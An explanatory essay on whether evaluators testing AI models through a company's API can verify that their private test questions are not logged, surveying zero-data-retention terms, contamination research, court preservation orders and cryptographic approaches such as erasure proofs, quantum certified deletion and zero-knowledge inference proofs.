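# Cryptographic guarantees that an API operator cannot log an evaluator's queries

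## Why the company being tested can read the test

A cryptographic guarantee against query logging would let an outsider test a company's AI model over the internet and know, from mathematics or hardware and not just from a promise, that the company cannot record the test. Ordinary services give no such guarantee. The developers of most leading models keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to themselves, so an outside person or body testing the model (the evaluator) reaches it through an application programming interface (API) run by the company that owns it (the operator). The evaluator sends a prompt and gets a response, which together make up a query. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that this arrangement exposes the evaluator's prompts to the model's owner in plain text.

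That matters because many evaluators keep a private test set, which is a set of questions they never publish so that nobody can train a model on them. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college admissions test. A human candidate remembers little of the exam afterwards. An API has to receive the full text of every question, so its operator could record them all.

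### The path of one question

Suppose one question in a private test set is a mathematics problem whose answer is 113. The evaluator's computer holds the problem, the answer key and a short program that submits questions and grades the responses. The program sends a request to the company containing the text of the problem, the name of the model being tested and an access key that identifies the evaluator's account.

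Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, encrypts everything the evaluator sends while it travels to the operator. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists TLS 1.2 or higher for data in transit and AES-256, a standard cipher, for stored data. Both protect well against outsiders, because someone who intercepts the traffic or steals a disk gets only ciphertext. But the operator is one end of the TLS connection, so its servers hold the session key and decrypt the request when it arrives.

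Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes two places where a request to its Claude models must be readable. The API server receives the prompt, splits it into tokens (the word fragments a model works on) and handles most of the request's logic. The inference server runs the model on specialised chips and generates the response. The response returns through the API server, TLS encrypts it again, and the evaluator's program checks whether the final answer is 113. Other companies may also be able to read the request. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the infrastructure provider that supplies the machines can read anything in their memory in a conventional deployment.

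Why not encrypt the question end to end, as messaging apps do? In a messaging app the far end is another person's phone, and the company in the middle relays ciphertext. Here the far end is the model, and the model is a file of numbers on the operator's own machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives the technical reason: running a model is a long series of operations such as matrix multiplication, which need the actual values of inputs and weights and produce the actual values of the output. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* draws the same conclusion for Apple's cloud, where the AI hardware needs unencrypted access to the request. (Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on ciphertexts, is an exception in principle. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature in 2025 for work on this scale.)

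The evaluator does not have to send the operator the answer key. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, a system for private benchmarking from Microsoft Research, write the test as questions $x_1, \dots, x_t$ with correct answers $l_1, \dots, l_t$. The model $M$ with weights $w$ computes $M(w, x_i)$. The evaluator sets $z_i = 1$ if that output matches $l_i$ and $z_i = 0$ otherwise, and the accuracy is $(z_1 + \dots + z_t)/t$. The operator needs $x_i$ and sees $M(w, x_i)$, but the evaluator can compare the output with $l_i$ on its own computers. Evaluators sometimes give the key away by putting solved test items into the prompt as examples or by asking the model to grade an answer against the reference. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, call this the worst possible case of data leaking.

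Withholding the answer key offers limited protection, because an operator can pay experts to solve the questions or give them to a stronger model. It may not even need correct answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without a key. They sampled 64 responses to each question, treated the most common final answer as correct, and rewarded the responses that agreed with it. This raised the score of a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems. The method does not work everywhere. The same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found significant gains only where the model already suited the task, which makes sense, since a majority vote among bad guesses teaches little. The trained model also improved on benchmarks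 it had not practised on, so the training did more than prepare it for one test. Still, an evaluator cannot compare models on equal terms if one of them has practised on the test questions.

### What the operator can do with the questions

The best-known danger is contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants in a model's training data. A developer can also tune a model towards a test without training on its items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchleaking", in which the test's own examples enter training, from "benchmaxxing", in which the developer synthesises similar examples, matches the answer format or guesses what the grader rewards. A developer could use a log of API queries for either, because the log contains the questions word for word and even a skim reveals their topics, format and difficulty.

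*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much contamination inflates a score. The researchers trained dozens of small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored close to clean ones. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to the top of the scale. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, performance fell back to the level of the uncontaminated models, which shows that the models had memorised the problems rather than learned mathematics.

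The loss on the reference solutions (how badly a model predicts their text) is a finer measure, and it dropped much sooner, after a single copy. In almost all the models, it fell below the lowest loss that the fitted scaling curve gives for clean training with unlimited computing power.

One evaluation run gives the operator one copy of the questions, and one copy spread through a pretraining corpus barely moved the scores. But evaluators repeat their runs and test each new model, which gives the operator more copies, and an operator can also fine-tune directly on the logged questions without diluting them in other text. The thresholds of 10 and 100 probably do not carry over to frontier models, because the largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters. Larger models gained more from a given number of copies, though further training on fresh text reduced the advantage.

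At a more realistic scale, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports on four public base models that kept generating text after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with their reference solutions, none of which were in the prompt. Rescoring all four models with no credit for leaked items cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first place to last, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The rule is strict, since a model may well be able to solve some of the items it has memorised. Developers can get these public test sets from the web, so the result shows how contamination affects a ranking but is not evidence about leaks through API logs.

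Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 212 papers that had tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the first year after ChatGPT's release. They found that 90 of the papers had submitted test data in a way that allowed OpenAI to train on it. This data amounted to about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. The estimate is good evidence that researchers hand over test data freely, but it counts only use of the ChatGPT website, because OpenAI's policy said that the company did not train on data sent through the API. Excluding API traffic therefore relies on the operator's word, which an evaluator would prefer not to do. None of these studies caught an operator training on an evaluator's API queries, and an outsider would struggle to do so, since the operator holds both the logs and the training data.

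Benchmark makers treat the risk as real anyway. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, keeps two hidden sets of 120 tasks each for ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It sends one set, which it calls "semi-private", to commercial APIs. The foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* requires zero data retention, a contractual promise by the operator not to store prompts or responses after processing, but acknowledges that tasks may still leak over time. The foundation therefore watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks, because a narrowing gap can mean exposure, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Anthropic attached a retention requirement to Claude Fable 5, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model.

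Disclosing some test sets can itself cause harm. An evaluator testing whether a model would help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may need prompts that contain dangerous detail, and a log of those prompts could be stolen. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that a leak of questions about national security could have large consequences. If the material is classified, disclosing it to the operator is already a breach, however well the operator behaves afterwards.

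The operator can also recognise who is asking. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that inferred from steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure that an official emissions test was under way, and then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need to detect a test this way, because it usually knows about every test in progress. Unlike a carmaker, it also keeps control of the product throughout. Knowing the scoring method helps too. If the owner of a classifier learns that the evaluator will count only true positives, it can make the classifier return "yes" more often, which raises the score even though false alarms also increase.

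### The mutual privacy problem

The model owner and the evaluator both have information to protect, and Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation. The model owner $M$ holds information $I_M$, and the evaluator $E$ holds $I_E$. Each wants to keep part of its own information private from the other ($P_M$ or $P_E$) and requires some of the other's information for the evaluation to go ahead ($R_M$ or $R_E$). A privacy problem exists when one party requires something the other wants to keep private, meaning that $P_M \cap R_E$ or $P_E \cap R_M$ is not empty. The problem is mutual when both intersections are non-empty.

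The owner's private set includes weights, architecture, training methods and data, sampling procedures, details of the safeguards, and sometimes even which version of the model is running. Much of this is also in the evaluator's required set, and therefore in $P_M \cap R_E$. For example, an evaluator may want to know the exact version, see the probabilities behind each token, or test a copy of the model without safeguards.

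The evaluator wants to keep its questions, methods and metrics private, and an owner has no obvious need to see them. But the owner does need assurance that the evaluator stays within the agreed bounds and handles sensitive access securely. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch what the evaluator does, which reveals the questions. Since the conflict comes from the monitoring, some other form of assurance could in principle satisfy the owner while keeping the questions private.

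Bucknall and colleagues also consider the view that evaluators should be open with the developer. After one audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this but reply that deeper access and better documentation would bring much of the same benefit while compromising the evaluator's independence less. That seems right for most test sets, though it assumes that evaluators can get such access. Evaluators have little leverage, since external evaluation has mostly been voluntary and a developer who dislikes the terms can refuse to take part.

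The three authors proposed cryptographic guarantees that an API operator is not logging an evaluator's interactions as future work, and in March 2025 they knew of no existing work aimed at this. Rajore and colleagues had already done private benchmarking, running models on hidden test sets with secure hardware and with cryptographic protocols, but their methods replace the ordinary API with a joint computation that both sides set up. The 2026 pilot in which Trask and colleagues tested a Google Gemini model inside a secure enclave did the same. Proving that an unmodified API keeps no record would be a different and harder problem.

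### Four goals and three kinds of operator

"The operator cannot log the queries" bundles together several demands that a given method may meet or miss separately:

1. The operator cannot read the query. It never holds the prompt or the response in plaintext.
2. The operator cannot keep the query. Whatever it handles during processing, no usable copy survives.
3. The operator cannot link the query to the evaluator. It may see the text but cannot tell that it belongs to a test, or whose test it is.
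4. The operator cannot swap the model. The responses come from the model that the evaluator meant to test.

An operator that cannot read a query has nothing useful to log, unless it stores the ciphertext and someone later breaks the encryption or obtains the key. A system that reliably erases prompts could still process them in plaintext, which would be enough for an ordinary mathematics benchmark but not for classified material. Unlinkability alone hides who sent a query but still lets the operator read every question, and distinctive wording can identify the evaluator.

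The fourth goal concerns honesty more than secrecy. Trask and colleagues call it veracity and discuss it alongside privacy, because whoever runs the computers can pretend to run one program while running another. A substitution can also happen without deceit. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how, on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 flagged some science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and Claude Opus 4.8 took over mid-task. The change was recorded only in a separate log event, so an evaluator who read only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

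How much protection an evaluator needs depends on whether it fears a careless, semi-honest or malicious operator. A careless operator means to keep its promises but fails, perhaps because an engineer left a debugging log on or a data pipeline added stored prompts to a training set. Balloccu and colleagues think it unlikely that even a well-meaning vendor could filter out test questions at scale, since they arrive wrapped in instructions, shortened or reworded. A semi-honest operator, as cryptographers use the term, follows the agreed protocol exactly but tries to learn whatever it can from the data it handles. According to Rajore and colleagues, the most efficient systems for joint computation on secret data assume this behaviour. A malicious operator may also break the protocol, for example by altering the software, storing what it promised to delete, or answering from a different model.

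With an ordinary API, a semi-honest operator can read the test as easily as a malicious one, because the protocol delivers the prompts in plaintext. The difference between the two matters once a protection is in place, because a scheme that hides prompts from an operator who runs the agreed code may not hide them from one who secretly changes it.

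## Promises not to keep queries

The easiest protection for an evaluator to get is the operator's promise not to keep queries. This promise usually takes the form of zero data retention (ZDR), which the ARC Prize Foundation demands. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) extends ZDR to eligible API customers, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* specifies that ZDR rules out storing prompts or responses "at rest", meaning in lasting storage, after the API returns the response. The operator still reads every query to answer it, and the query passes through several systems that can each make a copy.

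### Where copies arise

A request first reaches a gateway, the server that ends the encrypted connection, checks the access key and passes the request on. Gateways commonly write logs so that engineers can trace faults, and a badly configured gateway may log the whole prompt. Another company may run the gateway. According to OpenAI's current API documentation, OpenAI uses Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure firm, to decrypt requests sent to OpenAI's regional addresses for the United States and Europe, so Cloudflare's machines also handle those requests in plaintext.

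By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. These logs may contain prompts, responses, and the results from automated classifiers that screened them for misuse.

Running the model produces a less obvious copy of a query. For each token in a prompt, the model computes arrays of numbers, called keys and values, from the text and uses them whenever it generates a later token. Prompt caching saves these arrays so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for the next request with the same opening. An evaluator who puts the same long instructions before every question will trigger this constantly.

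Some features require storage. The operator has to keep saved conversations, uploaded files, and batch jobs (large sets of requests that it processes later) until the customer comes back for them.

It is harder to tell whether such promises cover crash dumps and backups. When a server program fails, the operating system may write the program's memory, including any prompt it was processing, to disk for engineers to examine. Backups copy entire databases and often follow their own deletion schedule. Anthropic's retention page mentions neither. A promise to store nothing at rest should cover both, but a careless operator can save a crash dump without anyone deciding to.

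### What ZDR covers and what it leaves out

OpenAI requires prior approval for zero data retention (ZDR), and Anthropic's staff enable it separately for each organisation. An evaluator who applies therefore tells the operator which account the tests may come from, so ZDR does not hide the evaluator's identity and may make it more obvious.

For an approved customer, the terms in late 2026 come to this:

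| Possible copy | OpenAI with ZDR | Anthropic with ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse-monitoring records | No prompts or responses, apart from some images | No prompts or responses unless a safety system flags them |
| Prompt cache | Encrypted keys and values for up to 24 hours | Keys, values and hashes in memory until the cache expires |
| Conversation state | None for ordinary requests; the Conversations and Assistants features fall outside ZDR | None for ordinary messages; hosted agent sessions fall outside ZDR |
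| Batch jobs | Outside ZDR; stored until deletion | Outside ZDR; stored for 29 days |
| Uploaded files | Outside ZDR; stored until deletion or expiry | Outside ZDR; stored until deletion or expiry |

An evaluator is likely to use several of the features that ZDR doesn't cover. OpenAI's API endpoint for running evaluations is ineligible and stores its data until someone deletes it. Batch processing, a natural choice for a test with thousands of questions, is ineligible at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic tells ZDR customers not to rely on the API to block ineligible features, because a request may succeed and its data would then fall under that feature's ordinary retention rules. One wrong setting in the test program could therefore cause the provider to store a whole private test set.

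Structured outputs, which force a response into a format the customer specifies, pose a smaller risk. Anthropic does not store the prompt or response, but it caches the format specification for up to 24 hours after its last use. If an evaluator lists the possible answers to a multiple-choice question in that specification, Anthropic caches those answers too.

The exceptions for misuse matter most to people who test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and responses for up to two years, even under ZDR. A mathematics benchmark will rarely set off the filters, but a test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack or a pathogen consists of the prompts the filters look for. The exception therefore most affects the test sets whose theft would do the most damage. Anthropic says in a separate help article that it keeps the classifier results for ZDR customers in any case.

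OpenAI's standing exception is narrower and hardly affects a text benchmark. OpenAI retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. However, it also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice. Under one of the replacement arrangements, its staff may read content that classifiers flag.

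Retention terms also depend on the model. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 unless it authorises an exception or the customer holds the data itself under a new scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI has been building a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, so it can keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its frontier models.

### What external evaluators get

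Outside groups that test a model before release usually negotiate their own terms. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared these terms across eight developers when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were current. It quotes Anthropic's statement that external evaluations "use API access with zero-data-retention settings to prevent content storage". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists "zero-data retention where needed" among what it gave outside testers. The institute's entry for OpenAI adds conditions, with zero data retention available on request if technically feasible during the period before release. OpenAI therefore decides whether an evaluator's request is feasible.

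The comparison has the same statement for Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, that the company neither logs nor retains inputs and outputs. The companies supplied this information themselves in answer to a survey. According to Google DeepMind's entry, company experts also receive the testers' raw data and evaluation materials and then rate the model's outputs for harm. A promise not to log queries gives little protection if the evaluator later hands over the transcripts. The comparison found no information on external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

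OpenAI has also published excerpts from its contracts with pre-release testers, and their confidentiality terms mostly protect the company. The outputs of an unreleased model and the tester's "work product" are both OpenAI's confidential information, and the tester needs written approval before publishing. Under one clause, the tester either retains the right to use the work product for research or receives a licence back from OpenAI, which implies that OpenAI owns it under some agreements. The excerpts do not define "work product", so a reader cannot tell whether it includes the test questions. They also contain no clause on how long OpenAI may keep the tester's prompts.

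### The European commitment

The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes a public version of the promise. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the code. In Appendix 3.5 of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Commission published in July 2025, signatories undertake not to undermine external evaluations by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" without the evaluators' "express permission".

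This clause goes further than ZDR because it restricts analysis as well as storage. Read literally, it would require an evaluator's permission even for the automated misuse screening that operators apply to ZDR traffic. But an operator can ask for that permission in the access agreement, and an evaluator who wants access may feel unable to refuse. The clause is also narrow, since it belongs to the rules for independent evaluators who assess systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as weapons development or loss of control over a model. It appears not to cover a benchmark maker who buys ordinary API access to measure reasoning ability.

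Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this commitment. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

Appendix 3.5 provides no procedure for checking whether a signatory has broken its promise. An evaluator cannot inspect the signatory's servers, so proof of a breach would probably have to come from inside the company, through an employee, internal records or an official inquiry. In a statement issued with the final text, the experts who led the drafting noted the limits of existing legal protection for whistleblowers and urged the EU's AI Office to open a dedicated channel for anonymous reports.

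### When a court overrides the settings

A court order can also force an operator to break a promise to delete data. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be more likely than others to delete their conversations, and that OpenAI was therefore destroying evidence. In January 2025 the court declined to make OpenAI preserve everything. On 13 May, however, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

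The order covered ordinary API traffic, which OpenAI would normally have deleted after 30 days. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) described its data commitments to API customers as "ironclad". It argued that the publishers' theory made no sense for the API, because API customers cannot delete individual logs to hide what they did. This looks like a good argument, but it failed. Wang had already refused to exempt API data at a hearing on 27 May, and on 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported.

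According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order did not affect API customers who used ZDR endpoints, or users of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. Wang had expressly excluded ChatGPT Enterprise at the May hearing. ZDR traffic was unaffected because OpenAI had no stored copy to preserve. The order therefore put an evaluator's queries under legal hold if it tested a model that summer through a standard account, but not if it had ZDR on an eligible endpoint. This is the best available evidence that ZDR gives more protection than the default terms, although it depends on OpenAI's own account of what its systems store.

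The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to save new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for data from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The company said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open this store, and only to meet legal obligations. The store is therefore an unlikely source of training data, but it still holds a copy of the questions that the evaluator expected to be deleted. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named, most of them news sites. A legal hold can therefore continue for particular customers after it has ended for everyone else.

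### An evaluator who plans for leaks

The ARC Prize Foundation does not rely on ZDR alone, and its current policy applies the same caution to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules a model must work out by playing. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reports that ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play 25, and the foundation divides the other 110 into semi-private and private sets.

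As with ARC-AGI-2, only the semi-private games go to commercial APIs. The ARC Prize Foundation gives only a few trusted parties access to the private set, which it uses to score entries in a competition for open-source solutions. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the fully private tasks as "theoretically free from leakage", but does not say this of any tasks sent through an API. The drawback of this separation is that proprietary models get no score on the best-protected tasks.

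The foundation also runs each semi-private evaluation only once, instead of averaging repeated runs, and limits how many systems it tests, partly to protect the hidden tasks. It leaves web search off because a model that searched for help could send the text of a task out to the web. Its policy includes personal as well as contractual relationships with the companies' researchers, which shows how much depends on trust.

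The foundation refused to test Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The dispute was over that model's terms, not Anthropic as a company. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic did not impose the same retention rule on its latest Opus model, and in July ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 90.4% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Few evaluators have this much leverage. A developer wants an ARC-AGI score for its launch announcement, but might not care if a small academic group declined to test its model.

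ARC-AGI-3 also complicates the foundation's check for leaks, which compares public with semi-private scores. The public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so the foundation expects models to score higher on the semi-private games even without a leak. A leak would widen that gap, whereas on ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, a leak would narrow the gap. When the foundation verifies community submissions, it accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 3 on ARC-AGI-2. A modest gain from leaked games could easily fall within that margin.

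### What a contract can do

Despite these weaknesses, a contract is still the sensible starting point for most evaluators. It requires little beyond negotiation, and the operator does not have to rebuild its servers. The evaluator also tests the same model that customers use, at normal speed and with the usual safeguards in place. This matters because a perfectly secret test of a different version may not show how the customers' model behaves.

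A contract also gives the operator a reason not to keep queries. An evaluator can sue over a breach, and other customers also depend on these terms. OpenAI's court filing describes businesses in healthcare, finance and legal research that build on its API and rely on its retention policies when they deal with their own clients. A company caught secretly keeping ZDR traffic to get a few thousand test questions would risk losing those customers, so deliberate cheating seems unlikely for a benchmark of ordinary difficulty. The argument is weaker when the questions concern national security, or when a top score on a famous benchmark is worth a great deal to the company.

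Incentives do less against a careless operator, which may not notice a stray log for months.

In either case the evaluator cannot tell from the exchange whether the operator kept the query. Suppose it sends the mathematics problem whose answer is 113 to two servers running the same model, and only one saves a copy. Both can return the same answer, with the same working, after the same delay. Either could also include a field stating that it kept no copy. To enforce the contract, the evaluator would need evidence of the stored copy, which is on the operator's machines.

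## Can an evaluator check that queries were not kept?

An operator cannot prove that it kept no copy of an evaluator's queries by sending disk records, a signed certificate of deletion, or the answer to any cryptographic challenge in addition to signing a contract, because an operator with a hidden copy could send the same things.

### The copying argument

A server that saved a query can return the same answer as one that did not, and it can respond identically to any later check. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a dishonest operator can save the query to a spare disk and then run the same software as an honest operator, with the same keys and inputs. It can then compute every message that the honest operator can.

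Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare encryption to a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe unopened has given up its contents, but someone who returns a digital ciphertext may have kept a copy, which they can decrypt if they later get the key. Poremba (2022), in *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors*, says certified deletion is impossible in conventional cloud computing without further assumptions. Cryptographers have tried to define the legal "right to be forgotten" precisely, but Poremba notes that one such attempt, by Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, assumes that the data collector is honest. An evaluator can't assume this about an API operator when checking whether the operator kept the queries.

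The argument has three premises: the operator can copy the data, it has somewhere to put the copy, and the evaluator sees nothing but messages. Proofs of secure erasure attack the premise about storage, and quantum encryption attacks the one about copying. Zero-knowledge proofs, despite the promising name, leave all three standing. (Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its own software, brings in a chip maker whom the evaluator must trust.)

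### Filling the whole memory

Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, wanted to clean malware off cheap wireless sensors from a distance. Their basic protocol for a device with $n$ bits of writable memory has two steps:

1. The verifier sends $n$ random bits, $R_1, \dots, R_n$, and the device writes them over its entire memory.
2. The device reads the $n$ bits back and returns them to the verifier.

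Nobody can compress truly random bits, so a device that returns enough of them to fill its memory had no room to store anything else. This holds no matter how much computing power the malware has.

Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device return a short checksum instead. The checksum is a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key, and the key is the last bits of the random stream. The device can't start calculating the code until the stream ends, so it must store the rest first. With an ordinary hash, the device could update the hash as the bits arrived and discard them. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, the transfer took about 59 seconds and the fastest checksum took another 28.

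The proof assumes that the verifier knows $n$, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device communicates with nothing else during the test. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the sensor's radio to prevent outside communication.

A data centre meets none of these conditions. The evaluator doesn't know how many drives the operator owns, and the operator can buy another. The machines are on a network, and jamming it would stop the service. The operator would also have to erase the model itself and reload the weights from some other store, which could also hold a copy of the queries. Even a small amount of unerased memory would be enough to keep them, since a thousand questions of a thousand characters each take up about one megabyte. A server needs far more working memory than that just to run the protocol.

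Later researchers have relaxed the requirement that the device be isolated during the test. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) observe that a device can trivially defeat the older protocols by outsourcing the calculation to a helper, and they prove three new protocols secure even when such helpers exist. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) describes an extension of Perito and Tsudik's design that uses distance bounding, in which the verifier times rapid rounds of challenge and response so that the device has no time to consult a distant helper. This is a real advance for sensors, but it proves to an evaluator only that one particular machine has erased its memory. Any copy sent elsewhere before the test began is unaffected.

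### Deleting a quantum ciphertext

The copying argument does not apply to quantum information, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can carry a 0 or a 1 in either of two ways, called the computational and Hadamard bases. Measuring the qubit in the basis the sender used reveals the bit, while measuring it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the bit.

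In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the sender takes a string $r$ of random bits and writes each one into a qubit, choosing the basis at random. The bits in the computational basis, $r|_I$, hide the message:

$$x' = \text{msg} \oplus H(r|_I) \oplus u$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $u$ is another random string that the sender keeps as part of the key, and $\oplus$ adds bits without carrying. The remaining bits, encoded in the Hadamard basis, serve as checks. The recipient can't tell the check qubits from the message-bearing ones. To delete the message, it measures every qubit in the Hadamard basis and sends back the results as an ordinary string of bits. The sender compares the check positions with its own record. If they match, the recipient has almost certainly measured the message-bearing qubits in the wrong basis too, which erased the information they held.

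Suppose the recipient cheats by measuring everything in the computational basis, so as to keep the bits that hide the message. Its answers at the check positions are then coin flips, and with 100 checks it gets all of them right with probability $2^{-100}$. To rule out subtler strategies, Broadbent and Islam use an uncertainty relation:

$$H_{\min}^{\epsilon}(X \mid E) + H_{\max}^{\epsilon}(Z \mid Z') \ge n$$

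The first term measures how uncertain someone holding any leftover quantum information $E$ remains about the computational results $X$. The second measures how much uncertainty about the true Hadamard results $Z$ of $n$ qubits remains given the recipient's reported string $Z'$. The parameter $\epsilon$ is a small probability of failure. A convincing certificate makes the second term small, which forces the first to be large.

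None of this helps with an ordinary API, because the operator needs the key to read a prompt and answer it, while Broadbent and Islam's proof requires the sender to withhold the key until it has the deletion certificate. A recipient with both the ciphertext and the key could read the message without disturbing the qubits and then produce a valid certificate. Once the operator has the text as ordinary bits, the copying argument applies again.

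Poremba avoids the ordering problem by combining certified deletion with homomorphic encryption, so the server never needs the key. The sender encrypts each bit as a quantum superposition of samples from "learning with errors", a problem about noisy linear equations that underlies much modern encryption. Measuring the ciphertext in the Fourier basis erases the bit and produces a short vector $\pi$ that satisfies $A\pi = y \pmod q$ for a public matrix $A$ and vector $y$. Anyone can check the equation, but finding a short solution from $A$ and $y$ alone is hard.

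Unlike homomorphic encryption alone, such a system would leave the server with no ciphertext that someone could break years later. But Poremba's security proof depends on an unproven conjecture about a hash function, and the operator would have to run the whole model on a quantum computer, while today's language models run on conventional chips. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) gives a version of certified deletion in which the sender needs only ordinary communication, so the evaluator could do without quantum equipment, though the operator would still need it.

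### Proofs that the model ran correctly

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to AI models. The operator publishes a fingerprint $H(W)$ of its secret weights $W$. For each input $x$, it then returns the output $y = f(x, W)$ with a proof that weights with this fingerprint produce $y$ from $x$. An operator that swaps in a cheaper model will fail the check, which is valuable to an evaluator for reasons other than query retention.

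The proof doesn't show whether the operator logged the query. It hides $W$ from the evaluator, but the operator needs $x$ in plaintext to build the proof. The operator can therefore save a copy of $x$ and still produce a valid proof about the run. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which presents a newer system of this kind, explicitly gives the operator all the user data in its threat model, and its proof is about "possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what". A trace is a record of the calculation, so proving that the operator has a compliant one doesn't show what else it has.

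These systems can even delay deletion. Because proving is slow, South and colleagues recommend "predict, then prove", where the operator answers at once and builds the proof later, perhaps only if a customer challenges the answer. Somebody has to keep the input until the proof is built. An evaluator who wants both proofs and ZDR would need the operator to finish each proof quickly and then discard the material.

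Speed is much less of an obstacle than it was. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds for one proof with a toy language model of 250,000 parameters. Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. It handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The overhead per chip was 72 to 94 times ordinary inference. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. At that price, proofs for a thousand-question test would cost $64.

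Solberg's proof is not zero-knowledge and would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses. It also covers an integer version of the model, whose most likely next token matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions. Song's system checks the model in its native arithmetic, but only by sampling, and at the default settings an operator could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. An evaluator can reasonably want these tools to verify which model it tested, but it would be a mistake to accept them as evidence about whether the operator stored its queries.

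### Proofs about the training data

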